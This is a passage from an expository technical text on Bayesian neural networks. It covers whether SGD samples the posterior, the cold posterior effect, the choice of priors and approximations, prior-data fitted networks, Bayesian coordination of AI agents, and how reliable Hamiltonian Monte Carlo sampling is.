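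There are about 10³⁰ possible lists, but a few tens of them made up 90% of the probability under both SGD and the posterior. The two probabilities for a given list typically agreed to within a factor of ten. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other optimisers, architectures and data sets. They explain the agreement by arguing that the weight-space volumes of different functions vary by so many orders of magnitude that the largest regions are also the easiest to reach.

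The agreement was much weaker with 20% of the training labels replaced by random ones. The lists that both methods found then accounted for 99.3% of the posterior probability but only 24.3% of the SGD runs, and SGD's test error was 13.4%, against 5.8% for the posterior. The experiment also cannot test calibration, because it keeps only the predicted labels and so treats a probability of 0.51 for an image the same as one of 0.99.

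Direct sampling avoids the Gaussian-process approximation. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), Peleg and Hein used Guess & Check, which draws random weights until a network fits the training set, with at most 32 training examples. The resulting networks did worse on new data than networks trained by SGD.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) reached 600 training images by using networks whose weights are each +1 or −1. They used a random walk to estimate how many of the weight settings with no training errors have each level of test accuracy. A random draw from these settings almost always has a test accuracy near the most common level. The table compares this most common accuracy with SGD's for the smallest of their three networks (about 76,000 weights). MNIST contains handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures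 of clothing.

| Training images | MNIST, random draw | MNIST, SGD | Fashion-MNIST, random draw | Fashion-MNIST, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 31.7% | 56.3% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 67.3% | 75.7% |

Across all three networks, both data sets, and training with and without random batches, the accuracy gap between gradient training and a typical random draw shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 300 images. Four of the twelve gaps then grew slightly between 300 and 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that SGD's bias matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. At 600 images, gradient training was still between 5 and 14 points more accurate than a typical draw. This supports the single network's accuracy but is evidence against the idea that SGD samples from the posterior. The comparison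 also leaves out Bayesian averaging, and an average over many random draws could be much more accurate than each draw alone.

Scherlis and Belrose think it is probably false that training real networks samples from the posterior. In a quadratic bowl, gradient descent shrinks the initial spread of the weights exponentially, and faster in directions with higher curvature. If one direction has ten times the curvature of another, then by the time the spread in the flatter direction has fallen to 37% of its starting value, it is about 8,100 times the spread in the steeper one. In the posterior, the ratio would be only about 3 if the data dominate the prior. Scherlis and Belrose find it more plausible that training reaches each low-loss region with probability proportional to the region's prior probability, which is a weaker claim. As indirect support, they trained an image classifier to fit its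 training set but do badly on held-out examples, and found that it occupied a smaller volume than a normally trained one. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, also argue for a partial match, in which SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior (one raised to a power) limited to the regions it can reach.

Even if SGD sampled the posterior perfectly, one training run would produce only one sample. On the disputed cat image described earlier, a single sample's prediction has a much higher expected loss than the average of many samples' predictions. Retraining from new random starts would give more samples to average, so the sampling argument, if right, also supports using deep ensembles.

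### Calibrated, but unable to tell noise from unfamiliarity

The calibration argument has a different limit, which remains even when a network meets all the argument's conditions. Suppose a network outputs 0.7 for each of 1,000 test images, and 700 of them are positive. Half are blurred pictures of familiar things. Each of these is positive with probability 0.7, and the image contains nothing that would allow a better prediction. The other 500 are sharp pictures of 100 types missing from the training set, with five of each type. All five pictures of a type have the same label, and 70 of the types are positive.

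The smooth calibration error on these images is zero. The post-processing gap is also zero, because the network outputs 0.7 for every image and no other single number would do better. The network is even calibrated within each half, since 350 of the 500 blurred images and 350 of the 500 unfamiliar ones are positive.

Suppose someone can pay for 100 more labels. Labelling one picture of each unfamiliar type determines the labels of the other 400 unfamiliar pictures, whereas labelling 100 blurred pictures leaves the expected log loss on the other 400 blurred pictures at 0.611 nats each. They would have no reason to prefer the first option if they saw only the network's outputs.

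Suppose a single network predicts a 0.7 probability of a positive label for every image in a set, some blurred and some unfamiliar. An ideal posterior would make the same predictions and have the same log loss. But all its weight settings would output 0.7 on the blurred images, while on each unfamiliar image, settings with 70% of the posterior probability would output nearly 1 and the rest nearly 0. The epistemic uncertainty would therefore be zero for the blurred images and close to 0.611 nats for the unfamiliar ones.

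The difference also matters when the mix of images changes. If one negative type grows from five images to 500, only 47% of the images are positive. The network still outputs 0.7, so its smooth calibration error rises from zero to 0.23. The theorem of Błasiok and colleagues still holds, but a small gap on the old mix does not guarantee a small gap on the new one.

Błasiok and colleagues extend their theory to multicalibration, which requires calibration within many groups at once. Requiring calibration within each of the 100 types would expose the problem, but checking it would take labels for every type, which the training set lacks. A defender of the single network could instead add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, or use an ensemble's computing resources for one larger network. An actual Bayesian neural network would not necessarily do better either. Its weight settings have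 to give different predictions for types on which the data provide little information, and whether they do depends largely on the prior.

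## The case that the standard posterior over weights is the wrong target

A Bayesian neural network's predictions on unfamiliar images depend largely on its prior, and almost nobody believes the usual one, which gives every weight an independent Gaussian distribution mainly for convenience. The usual likelihood is also doubtful, because it treats each label as one draw from the network's predicted probabilities, although people filter and clean image data sets before training. The posterior average is guaranteed to predict at least as well as any alternative only if both the prior and the likelihood are right. If they are wrong, even an exact integral averages over the wrong distribution, and using a MAP estimate instead may lose little of value.

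Most of the evidence for this view comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately sharpened the posterior and got better predictions.

### Temperature

The posterior at temperature T is

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

A temperature of T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. Posteriors with T below 1 are called cold, and those with T above 1 are called warm. If one weight setting has twice the density of another at T = 1, it has about 1,000 times the density at T = 0.1 and about 10³⁰ times at T = 0.01. As T goes to zero, all the probability concentrates at the highest peak, which is the MAP estimate, so lowering T from 1 towards 0 moves gradually from averaging over weight settings to maximising the density.

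In the one-weight network described earlier, the averaged probability of a positive label at x = 10 is 0.87 at T = 1. It rises to 0.998 at T = 0.1, close to the 0.9998 that the MAP estimate gives.

Cooling the posterior to T = 0.1 has the same effect as counting every training example ten times and dividing the variance of a Gaussian prior by ten, though some researchers cool only the likelihood. Because each example was observed only once, a cold posterior is more certain than is justified by Bayes' rule. Cold posteriors often predict better than the standard posterior, a finding called the cold posterior effect, even though they should predict worse if the model is right.

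### Worse than ordinary training at T = 1

The effect got its name from Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* They tested two networks: ResNet-20, an image classifier, on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and a text network that judged whether film reviews were positive. Their sampler keeps a velocity m for the weights and repeats two updates:

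m ← (1 − hγ)m − h∇E(w) + √(2γhT) ξ

w ← w + hm

Here E is the energy defined earlier (minus the log of the unnormalised posterior), h is the step size, γ is a friction coefficient and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise. Each update estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples. At T = 0 the noise term vanishes and the updates become ordinary SGD with momentum, so one program can cover the whole range from training to sampling. Wenzel and colleagues also rescaled the steps layer by layer and lowered the step size in cycles, saving the weights at the end of each cycle.

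At T = 1, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained with SGD. For ResNet-20, accuracy and cross-entropy both improved markedly once T fell below 0.1, and lowering T also reduced expected calibration error. On film reviews, results were best with T between about 0.01 and 0.2.

Averaging over networks still helped in this experiment, although the distribution that Bayes' rule prescribes was a poor one to average over. At T = 10⁻⁴, the average over sampled ResNet-20 networks beat the single SGD network. Each sample at that temperature should sit very near a local minimum of the loss, so the average probably resembles a deep ensemble.

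Wenzel and colleagues also found that earlier papers had used cold posteriors, sometimes by accident. One paper set T to 1/√n through a programming mistake, and another counted its data five times to allow for augmentation. Wenzel's group knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1.

### Data augmentation

Augmentation, as described earlier, muddles the likelihood. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* found little cold posterior effect with a much more expensive sampler and attributed most of it to augmentation. Ng, van der Heide and colleagues (2024), in *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning*, used the Wenzel sampler on ResNet-20 with and without augmentation. Their test accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

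| | SGD | T = 1 | Tuned temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without augmentation | 84.9% | 89.1% | 89.9% |
| With augmentation | 91.9% | 88.4% | 92.8% |

Without augmentation, the ordinary posterior beat SGD, though SGD's result varied a lot between runs. Augmentation raised SGD's accuracy by seven points and slightly lowered the ordinary posterior's. So augmentation explains why the ordinary posterior did worse than SGD in this experiment, but cooling still helped slightly without augmentation.

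Attempts to correct the likelihood have not removed the effect either. Ng and colleagues report that Seth Nabarro and colleagues built a model that treats augmented copies properly and still found the effect. Sanyam Kapoor and colleagues adjusted the power of the likelihood to account for the number of copies, but this did not remove the effect on its own.

The effect also appears without data augmentation. Deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, trains a network by trial and error to predict the future reward of each action. In *Priors Matter* (2025), van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan ran a Bayesian version on small video games at temperatures from 0 to 1. Colder posteriors scored higher, even on the game used to tune the settings at T = 1. This is surprising because the agent uses its uncertainty to decide what to explore, so understating that uncertainty should lower its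 score. Even on a task designed to test exploration, an ensemble of MAP estimates did better than samples from the posterior.

### Labels cleaner than the likelihood assumes

Laurence Aitchison's explanation is based on how people build data sets. Suppose they keep a picture only if ten labellers independently agree on its label. If each labeller answers "cat" with probability p, all ten do so with probability p¹⁰, but the standard likelihood uses only p. The correct likelihood is then the standard one raised to the tenth power, which is what setting T = 0.1 does to the likelihood. On this account, cooling corrects a likelihood that overestimates the noise in the labels.

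The argument fits one of the tests by Wenzel and colleagues. When they generated artificial data from networks with weights drawn from the prior, so that the model was exactly right, T = 1 gave the best predictions. But T = 10⁻⁴ would correspond to 10,000 labellers per picture, and few data sets have even ten.

More generally, any cold posterior is also an ordinary posterior for a different model, as Zhang (2024) shows in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*. The likelihood of one label, raised to the power 1/T, splits into two factors:

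p(y | x, w)^(1/T) = q(y | x, w) × Z(x, w)

where Z is the sum of p(y′ | x, w)^(1/T) over all classes y′, and q is a proper set of class probabilities. With two classes and T = 0.5, a prediction of 0.8 becomes 0.94 in q. The factor Z joins the prior. It is 1 for a certain prediction and 0.5 for an even one, so the new prior favours weights that classify the training images confidently. Zhang concludes that tuning T amounts to choosing a less mistaken likelihood and prior.

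If q is the better model of the labels, predictions should also average q rather than p. Ng and colleagues found that averaging q generally worked better than averaging p on three regression data sets and on handwritten digits, but not on CIFAR-10, where Wenzel and colleagues had shown the effect. The new prior is also odd because it depends on the training images.

Zhang adds that a wrong model produces the effect only if the posterior underfits. To see why, raise just the likelihood to a power β, and let ℓ(w) be the log likelihood of the training data. For a new example (x, y), differentiating the log of the averaged prediction gives

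d/dβ log p(y | x, D) = E[ℓ(w) | D, x, y] − E[ℓ(w) | D]

The right side is how much updating on the new label would change the posterior's average fit to the old data. If new examples would on average improve that fit, the posterior at β = 1 underfits the old data, and cooling it slightly improves predictions.

### Priors that nobody believes

A Gaussian prior on weights is hard to defend as a belief, because nobody has beliefs about individual weights. The prior matters through the distribution over functions it implies, and in a deep network that distribution can be strange in ways the designer never intended.

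Even a tiny model shows how a prior can cause the effect without any sampling error. Suppose an unknown number w has a standard Gaussian prior, and we observe it once with Gaussian noise of variance 1. We then predict a second observation. If the true value is w*, the temperature that minimises the expected log loss is

T = (1 + w*²) / 2

The best temperature is 0.5 when the true value is 0, 1 when it is 1 or −1, and 2.5 when it is 2. The ordinary posterior is best on average over true values drawn from the prior, but a colder or warmer one can be better for a particular true value. In this example, a cold posterior is better when the true value is closer to the prior's centre than expected under the prior.

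With plenty of data this dependence disappears in simple models. Ng and colleagues quote a formula from Watanabe's singular learning theory for the expected test loss at temperature T, above the loss of the best weight setting:

[T(λ − ν) + ν] / n

Here λ is the learning coefficient from the formula for p(D), and ν is a second constant, the singular fluctuation. In a well-specified regular model with d parameters, both equal d/2, so the formula no longer depends on T. In a neural network λ and ν can differ, and ν depends on T in a way nobody has worked out. The formula also describes the limit of large n, where the prior no longer matters, so we can learn little from it about networks whose data leave many weights undetermined.

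Vincent Fortuin and colleagues tested priors directly with a sampler. Ng and colleagues report that, in these tests, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss under priors that have heavier tails than a Gaussian and so allow occasional large weights. However, those posteriors tended to predict worse than cold posteriors with a Gaussian prior. Calibration error was often lower at warmer temperatures, so the best temperature also depended on the metric.

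Van der Vaart and colleagues examined the weights of trained Q-learning networks and found heavier tails than a Gaussian's. A Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails, matched the weights more closely and improved the agents' scores. A prior learned from other tasks improved the scores further. Trained weights are an imperfect guide to a good prior, however, since the optimiser and the random initialisation also shape them. Statistical tests also rejected the usual Gaussian likelihood for the errors and a popular logistic alternative.

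### A faulty sampler

All of these explanations assume that the samplers came close to the posterior. The statistician Yuling Yao doubted that they had in the blog post *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?* (2020). The sampler used by Wenzel and colleagues omits the accept-or-reject step that would correct its errors, and Yao thought they should have checked whether several chains agreed. Even in toy networks, the sampler's results visibly differed from those of a more accurate method. Yao suggested that the fault might lie with the Langevin dynamics behind the sampler rather than with Bayesian inference.

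Wenzel and colleagues checked their simulation by comparing statistics of the velocities and gradients with their theoretical values. Such checks can reveal a badly simulated chain, but a chain can pass them while missing distant parts of the posterior. Ng and colleagues reply that the effect also arises in models where one can calculate the posterior exactly, so bad sampling cannot be the whole cause.

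Yao himself gave such a case, a linear regression with 100 examples and 20 inputs in which the accurate posterior predicted worse on average than a variational approximation that was too narrow. In a postscript, Andrew Gelman agreed that a correct model would justify using the full posterior, but he thinks no model is correct. He added that he sometimes encounters problems where the peak makes more sense than the full posterior.

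### Which approximation matters more than which prior

Long sampling runs take more compute than most practitioners have, so they use faster approximations. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested seven of these approximations on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10. They combined the approximations with Gaussian, Laplace, Student-t and Cauchy priors, the last of which have extremely heavy tails, at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. They trained without data augmentation, repeated each run with three random seeds and used SGD with weight decay as the MAP baseline.

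Two of the methods, Bayes by Backprop and IVON, are mean-field variational methods, which fit an independent Gaussian to each weight. A third is a Laplace approximation that also treats the network's output as linear in the weights near the peak. The other four train several networks together and keep them from all reaching the same solution, two by pushing apart their weights and two by pushing apart their predictions.

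The choice of prior made almost no difference. For a given method and data set, the accuracy curves for the four families of priors largely overlapped at every temperature. Results depended much more on the method. The variational methods improved a great deal at lower temperatures but were the weakest overall, even at their best temperatures. The Laplace approximation had good log loss but poor calibration error, and its response to temperature varied. The groups of networks often matched or beat SGD and changed little with temperature, although groups trained to push their networks' predictions apart were slightly more sensitive.

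Cheng and colleagues suggest that cooling compensates for errors in the Gaussian approximations. They cite a proof by Odgers and others that mean-field methods can make predictions too uncertain even while making the weights too certain. For example, suppose a model's output is the sum of two weights. The data determine the sum well, with a posterior variance of 0.02, but barely constrain the difference, which has a variance of 2. Each weight alone then has a variance of about 0.5. The best mean-field fit gives each weight a variance of only 0.02, but because it ignores their correlation, the variance of the sum is 0.04, twice the correct value. Setting T to 0.5 brings it back to 0.02. Cooling helps in this example even though nothing is wrong with the exact posterior.

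A cold posterior effect under a variational method is therefore weak evidence against the exact posterior. The stability of the groups of networks is not strong evidence for the exact posterior either. A few networks near separate peaks hardly represent the width of each peak, so changing the temperature may have little effect.

The study leaves open whether priors matter. Cheng and colleagues kept the scale of each prior fixed and compared only simple families. They also selected training settings by accuracy, which may have disadvantaged methods that estimate uncertainty better. Fortuin's earlier experiments found that priors mattered with a sampler but hardly at all with a mean-field method, so a crude approximation may hide the prior's influence.

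### Exact predictions that stay uncertain

A model whose predictive distribution has an exact formula avoids approximation error. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, built such a model from regression networks with one hidden layer. They drew 200,000 settings of the inner weights from a Gaussian and used this finite list as the prior. For each setting, the outer weights form a linear model with an exact solution. The normalising constant is then a sum of 200,000 terms, and the prediction is a weighted mixture of 200,000 Gaussians.

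With ten inputs, up to 98% of the settings contributed noticeably to the prediction. A single setting often dominated when there were more inputs and about as many hidden units as training examples. But a finite list might have missed better settings, so Fisher and Marzouk next constructed 1,000 that should all fit the training data as well as theory allows. These had the same likelihood but still made different predictions at new points.

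Fisher and Marzouk then increased the number of examples, inputs and hidden units in proportion. The variance of the predictions grew. The prior continued to matter however much data arrived, because the network grew along with the data. They infer that the full Bayesian prediction may be poorly calibrated in such networks.

I think that inference goes beyond their evidence, which concerns how wide the predictions are. A wide prediction is miscalibrated only if outcomes fall closer to its centre than its width implies. If the data are consistent with several functions, the width is correct. They also chose the second prior by hand to favour settings that fit equally well. Their results do not support using a single network either, because a prediction based on one good setting is overconfident compared with the exact average.

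### Networks that learn the average from simulated data

Another response is to keep the averaging but replace the prior over weights with a prior over data sets. A prior-data fitted network learns from simulated tables. A program creates a rule that connects inputs to labels, generates a table from it and hides some of the labels. The network learns to predict the hidden labels from the rest of the table by minimising cross-entropy over millions of such tables. Given a real table, the trained network predicts the missing labels in a single pass, without further training.

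No prediction has a lower expected loss on the simulated tables than the exact posterior average under the simulator's distribution of rules, so the network learns to approximate that average without anyone computing a posterior or its normalising constant. Like the Scientist AI predictor, it uses a single setting of its weights to represent an average over something other than those weights, in this case the simulator's rules. Its designers can also judge whether the simulated tables resemble real ones, which is hard to do with a Gaussian over weights.

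Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, measured how close the approximation gets to π. Current simulators are too complicated to calculate π, so the researchers built a simpler one, in which a small random network with two hidden layers and Gaussian weights produces the labels. For each of 512 test tasks per network size, they estimated π by running 24 MCMC chains. They compared these estimates with the predictions of TabICLv2, a recent network of this kind that they had trained from scratch on 3.2 million simulated tables.

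The network's predictions closely matched the MCMC average, which had a slightly lower loss. With at least 1,024 labelled rows, a tenth of the inputs accounted for over 80% of the divergence, and these were mostly near the boundary between the classes. The gap also widened on inputs that are rare under the simulator. With 4,096 rows, the network's prediction fell outside the range of all 24 chains for more than a third of inputs. The network was still almost perfectly calibrated overall, so good calibration does not prove that a network has found the Bayesian average.

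Uncertainty about the network's own weights remains. Hülskamp and colleagues trained several copies of the network, each on separate simulated data. More data and larger networks reduced the disagreement between the copies only slowly. Averaging the copies improved the log predictive density on real tables by 1.7% to 3.1%, and sampling around each copy added at most 0.42% more. An average of eight full-size networks beat its typical member on all 51 real data sets in one benchmark.

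A Bayesian treatment of these weights raises the problem of temperature again. The designers can simulate as many tables as they like, and the ordinary posterior would concentrate around its peaks as they added more. Hülskamp and colleagues therefore had to choose how many tables to count in the posterior.

The approach also does not guarantee a good prior. Even a perfect approximation of π is the wrong average if real tables follow rules that the simulator rarely or never produces.

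### Bayesian reasoning between AI agents

A more radical proposal is to leave a large language model's trained weights unchanged and apply Bayes' rule to the system that decides how to use the model. Many AI products now combine several agents, such as one that writes code, one that checks it for security problems and one that runs tests. In *Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent* (2026), Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues argue that the layer coordinating these agents should keep explicit probabilities. Wilson, who made the case for averaging over weights, is a co-author.

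Some researchers think a posterior over a language model's weights takes too much computation and has unclear benefits. It also might not represent the relevant uncertainty. A model can spread probability over several next words because several phrasings are equally good, even if they all give the same answer. It can also assign high probability to one next word when it is uncertain whether the whole task will succeed.

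In their coding example, the uncertain quantity y is whether a program will pass its tests. When agent i sends a message z, the coordinating layer updates its probability r(y) by

new r(y) ∝ r(y) × p_i(z | y)^α

where p_i(z | y) is how often that agent sends such a message when the outcome is y, and α expresses how far to trust it. The normalising constant is a sum of two terms.

Suppose a program has a 0.5 probability of passing, and a checker reports no problems for 90% of programs that pass and 30% of those that fail. With α = 1, one clean report raises the probability to 0.75, and three independent clean reports would raise it to 0.96. If the second and third reports only repeat the first, they add no information, and setting α = 1/3 for each report keeps the probability at 0.75. Since α plays the role of 1/T, this correction warms the posterior, which is appropriate when the model counts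 the same evidence more than once. Cooling is appropriate when the model gives evidence too little weight, such as labels on which ten people agreed.

The probability that the program works then guides what to do next. Suppose that releasing a working program has a value of 10, releasing a broken one has a value of −20, and running a conclusive test subtracts 1. At a probability of 0.75, releasing at once has an expected value of 2.5, while testing first and releasing only if the program passes has an expected value of 6.5. Testing first is the best choice whenever the probability is between 0.1 and 0.95.

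Papamarkou and colleagues offer design patterns and worked examples but no experiment. They acknowledge that there is little evidence that ordinary prompting performs worse without an explicit Bayesian layer, particularly on short tasks where mistakes are easy to correct. The layer's estimates of how reliable its agents are, or how strongly their errors are correlated, can also be wrong. But developers can check the assumed probabilities against a log of past outcomes, because the tests eventually show whether each program works, while no such log exists for the weights of a neural network.

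## Whether the posterior can be sampled well enough to use

The dispute over cold posteriors depends partly on whether the samplers drew from a distribution even roughly close to the posterior. A sampler is limited by computing time and by the difficulty of telling whether a chain has covered the whole distribution.

### Sampling with the training gradient

The basic Metropolis–Hastings chain described earlier does not need p(D), which cancels from its acceptance ratio. But it proposes random changes to the weights, and when there are many weights, nearly every large change ruins the fit. The steps therefore have to be tiny, and a random walk takes about 10,000 steps to get 100 step lengths from where it began. Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, calls this hopelessly slow for anything but toy problems.

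Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) proposes distant points that still have a good chance of acceptance. It treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over the energy surface E(w), which is minus the log of the unnormalised posterior. Each iteration gives the particle a random momentum m, with one standard Gaussian number per weight, and then repeats a "leapfrog" step of size h:

m ← m − (h/2)∇E(w)

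w ← w + hm

m ← m − (h/2)∇E(w)

The gradient is the same one that backpropagation computes in training, and the updates closely resemble gradient descent with momentum. At the end of the trajectory, the chain computes the total energy H = E(w) + |m|²/2 and accepts the new weights with probability

min(1, exp(H at the start − H at the end))

Including log p(D) in E would add the same number at both ends, so it would cancel. If the computer simulated the motion exactly, H would stay constant and the chain would accept every proposal. Finite steps cause errors in H, but these tend to oscillate instead of building up. In a network with 239,370 weights that Neal trained on CIFAR-10, the error stayed within about 0.3 over 100 steps. A proposal that increases H by 0.3 still has a 74% chance of acceptance.

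Each of these gradients covers the whole training set. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) uses a small random batch instead, as ordinary training does:

w ← w − h∇Ê(w) + √(2h) ξ

Here ∇Ê is the batch's estimate of the full gradient and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise. Without the noise term, the update is plain SGD. Wenzel and colleagues used a version of SGLD with momentum. SGLD omits the accept-or-reject test because computing E exactly would take a pass through all the data. It therefore doesn't correct the errors from the finite step size and from the batch noise, which adds to ξ.

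For a single weight whose posterior is Gaussian with variance 1, we can calculate both errors. If the batch gradient has noise variance g², the chain settles at a variance of

(1 + hg²/2) / (1 − h/2)

With exact gradients and h = 0.2, this is 1.11. With g² = 10 at the same h, it is 2.2, more than twice the correct value. Both errors go to zero as h shrinks, but the chain then needs more steps to move the same distance.

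### The 2021 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues tried to approximate the posterior as closely as their hardware allowed. They used 512 TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, and did not claim the method was practical. Their main experiment used a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with a Gaussian prior of variance 1/5, a temperature of 1 and no data augmentation. They replaced batch normalisation, which makes the prediction for one image depend on the others in its batch, and used a smooth activation function instead of ReLU.

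To decide how long each trajectory should be, they considered a weight whose distribution is Gaussian with standard deviation α. The particle then swings back and forth like a mass on a spring:

w(t) = w(0) cos(t/α) + α m(0) sin(t/α)

At t = πα/2 the first term is zero, so the new weight is α times the random momentum, an independent draw from the Gaussian. For a prior variance of 1/5 this time is 0.702, which takes 70,248 leapfrog steps at a step size of 0.00001. This calculation is for the prior, but Izmailov and colleagues found that most weights had about the same spread in the posterior. Shorter trajectories gave worse accuracy and log-likelihood.

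They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, for a total of 720. Each leapfrog step takes one epoch (a pass through the training data), so all 870 samples took about 61 million epochs. Training the network once with SGD took 500 epochs, and training an ensemble of 50 networks took 25,000. One HMC sample took as many epochs as 140 SGD training runs. At roughly an hour per sample, each chain ran for about 12 days.

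The table gives average results over three runs of each method. The last column compares each method with HMC, except that for HMC itself it compares one chain with the other two combined.

| | Accuracy, ordinary test images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Same top class as HMC, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
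| Mean-field variational | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Single SGD network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |

On ordinary test images, HMC was six percentage points more accurate than a single SGD network. It also had the best accuracy and log-likelihood on CIFAR-100 and on film reviews. On five small regression data sets, it almost always matched or beat the alternatives. SGD had the worst expected calibration error on the image data, and the other methods had similar errors to one another.

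The individual samples are often overconfident. For some test images, the predicted probability of the true label varies between nearly 1 and nearly 0 along the chain, and only the average is sensible. That average is slightly underconfident on CIFAR-10, where the deep ensemble and the variational method were better calibrated.

These results are all at T = 1. On film reviews, Izmailov and colleagues also tried temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood, although a somewhat colder posterior gave slightly lower calibration error.

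Versions of *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* differ on whether HMC beats deep ensembles. The published abstract reports "significant performance gains over standard training and deep ensembles". Another version, on a New York University website and apparently an earlier draft, mentions gains over standard training only. Its main text puts ensembles "on par with HMC" on the CIFAR data, but one of its figure captions puts HMC consistently ahead.

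Differences in training data explain much of the discrepancy. HMC used 40,960 of the 50,000 training images so that they would divide evenly among the chips. In the draft, the ensembles trained on all 50,000. HMC reached 90.7% accuracy and the ensemble 90.5%, but the ensemble had the better log-likelihood (−0.293 against −0.306). In the final version, every method trained on the same 40,960 images, and HMC was about one percentage point more accurate than the ensemble. This comparison is fairer, so HMC does beat ensembles here, but its lead nearly disappeared when the ensembles had 22% more images.

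The SGD baseline is also weaker than what practitioners would use, because it was trained without data augmentation. With augmentation, Ng and colleagues got 91.9% from a single ResNet-20, higher than any accuracy in the table.

The corrupted images came from a standard set that applies 16 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and frost, at five intensities. On these images, HMC was six points worse than the ensemble and about level with one SGD network. At high intensities it was worse than SGD, apparently because noise degrades the predictions of its individual samples more than those of SGD networks. Among the samplers that need less compute, those whose predictions were closer to HMC's tended to be less accurate on corrupted images. Izmailov and colleagues suspect that Bayesian methods that do well on such images may do so because they approximate the posterior badly.

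They also tested whether a CIFAR-10 network's confidence could separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The score is the probability that a random familiar image gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing scores 0.5. The posterior average from HMC did slightly better than the ensemble, scoring 0.857 against 0.853 with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar set and 0.881 against 0.853 with photographs of house numbers. The Mahalanobis method, a detector built for the purpose, scored 0.882 on CIFAR-100 and did much better than both on house numbers, at 0.991.

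### The dispute over convergence

A chain can run for millions of epochs and still miss most of the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that no diagnostic can rule this out. They checked whether their three chains agreed, using a statistic called R̂. Let W be the average variance of some quantity within a chain, and b the variance of the chains' averages. For three long chains, their formula is approximately

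R̂ ≈ 1 + (4/3) b/W

An R̂ near 1 means the chains' averages differ little compared with the variation inside each chain. For predicted probabilities on test examples, R̂ was below 1.1 in 91% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98% on film reviews. Most weights also had a small R̂, but for some it was very large. An R̂ of 50 would mean the chains' averages are spread about six times as widely as the samples within a chain. The researchers concluded that HMC mixes imperfectly in weight space but found no evidence of poor mixing in predictions.

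That conclusion is a little too favourable. On CIFAR-10, 9% of the predicted probabilities had an R̂ of 1.1 or more, and a single chain chose the same top class as the other two combined for only 94.0% of test images. The average total variation distance between their predictions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences over the classes, was 0.074. If each chain supplied 240 independent draws, chance alone would give a distance of about 0.02 for an image with two plausible classes whose probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3 across the posterior. It would give a smaller distance for most test images, because their probabilities vary less. So either the samples within a chain are strongly correlated or the chains cover somewhat different sets of functions.

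Other evidence suggests that each chain does explore the posterior widely. Izmailov and colleagues plotted the posterior on a two-dimensional slice through three samples from one chain, and the samples lay on three peaks that looked separate. A chain is extremely unlikely to jump between isolated peaks, so a region of high density probably connects these three outside the slice. For a fixed amount of compute, predictions from two or three chains were also only slightly better than those from one.

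Some critics believe that the HMC chains did not sample the posterior properly. They claim that the HMC average generalises worse than SGD, and argue that an exact Bayesian average should do at least as well as SGD because simple functions generalise well and occupy far more of the weight space than complex ones. They infer that the sampler spent too much time in small regions of that space.

The starting claim is false for ordinary test images, where HMC did much better than SGD. Results on corrupted images give it some support. But the posterior average is guaranteed to have the lowest expected loss only when new examples follow the same model as the training data, and blurred or frosted images do not. The results are therefore weak evidence of a faulty sampler, because an exact posterior could do just as badly on those images.

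The critics also argue, independently of that claim, that agreement between predictions cannot show that a chain has mixed well, because the posterior is a distribution over weights. They are partly right, since R̂ only compares the chains with one another. Suppose one region holds 90% of the posterior and another holds 10%, and the two predict different labels for an image. If all three chains start in the smaller region and never leave, every R̂ is close to 1 and the averaged prediction is wrong. The three chains in the study all started from the same kind of random initialisation, so they could all have missed part of the posterior in this way.

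However, the predictions can still be right when the chains mix poorly in the weights. Two chains exploring mirror-image copies of one peak would have a huge R̂ for the swapped weights but make identical predictions. Wiese and colleagues proved that one copy is enough for prediction.

The critics' proposed mechanism is also doubtful. They suspect that the chains spend too long in small regions because they hop rapidly between regions. But once a chain with an accept-or-reject test has converged, it crosses from a large region to a small one as often as it crosses back. If it crosses frequently, it will spend about 90% of its time in a region with 90% of the probability. Small regions get too much weight when chains cross too rarely, because the starting points then determine each region's weight. The critics have found a gap in the evidence, but they have not shown that the samples are wrong.

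### Cheaper samplers

HMC took 61 million epochs, so it can serve only as a reference for other methods. Neal ran it on CIFAR-10 with a single graphics card, and 500 iterations of 200 passes each took 11 days. To save time, he skipped the accept-or-reject test for the first 300 iterations, when the chain had not yet reached the posterior.

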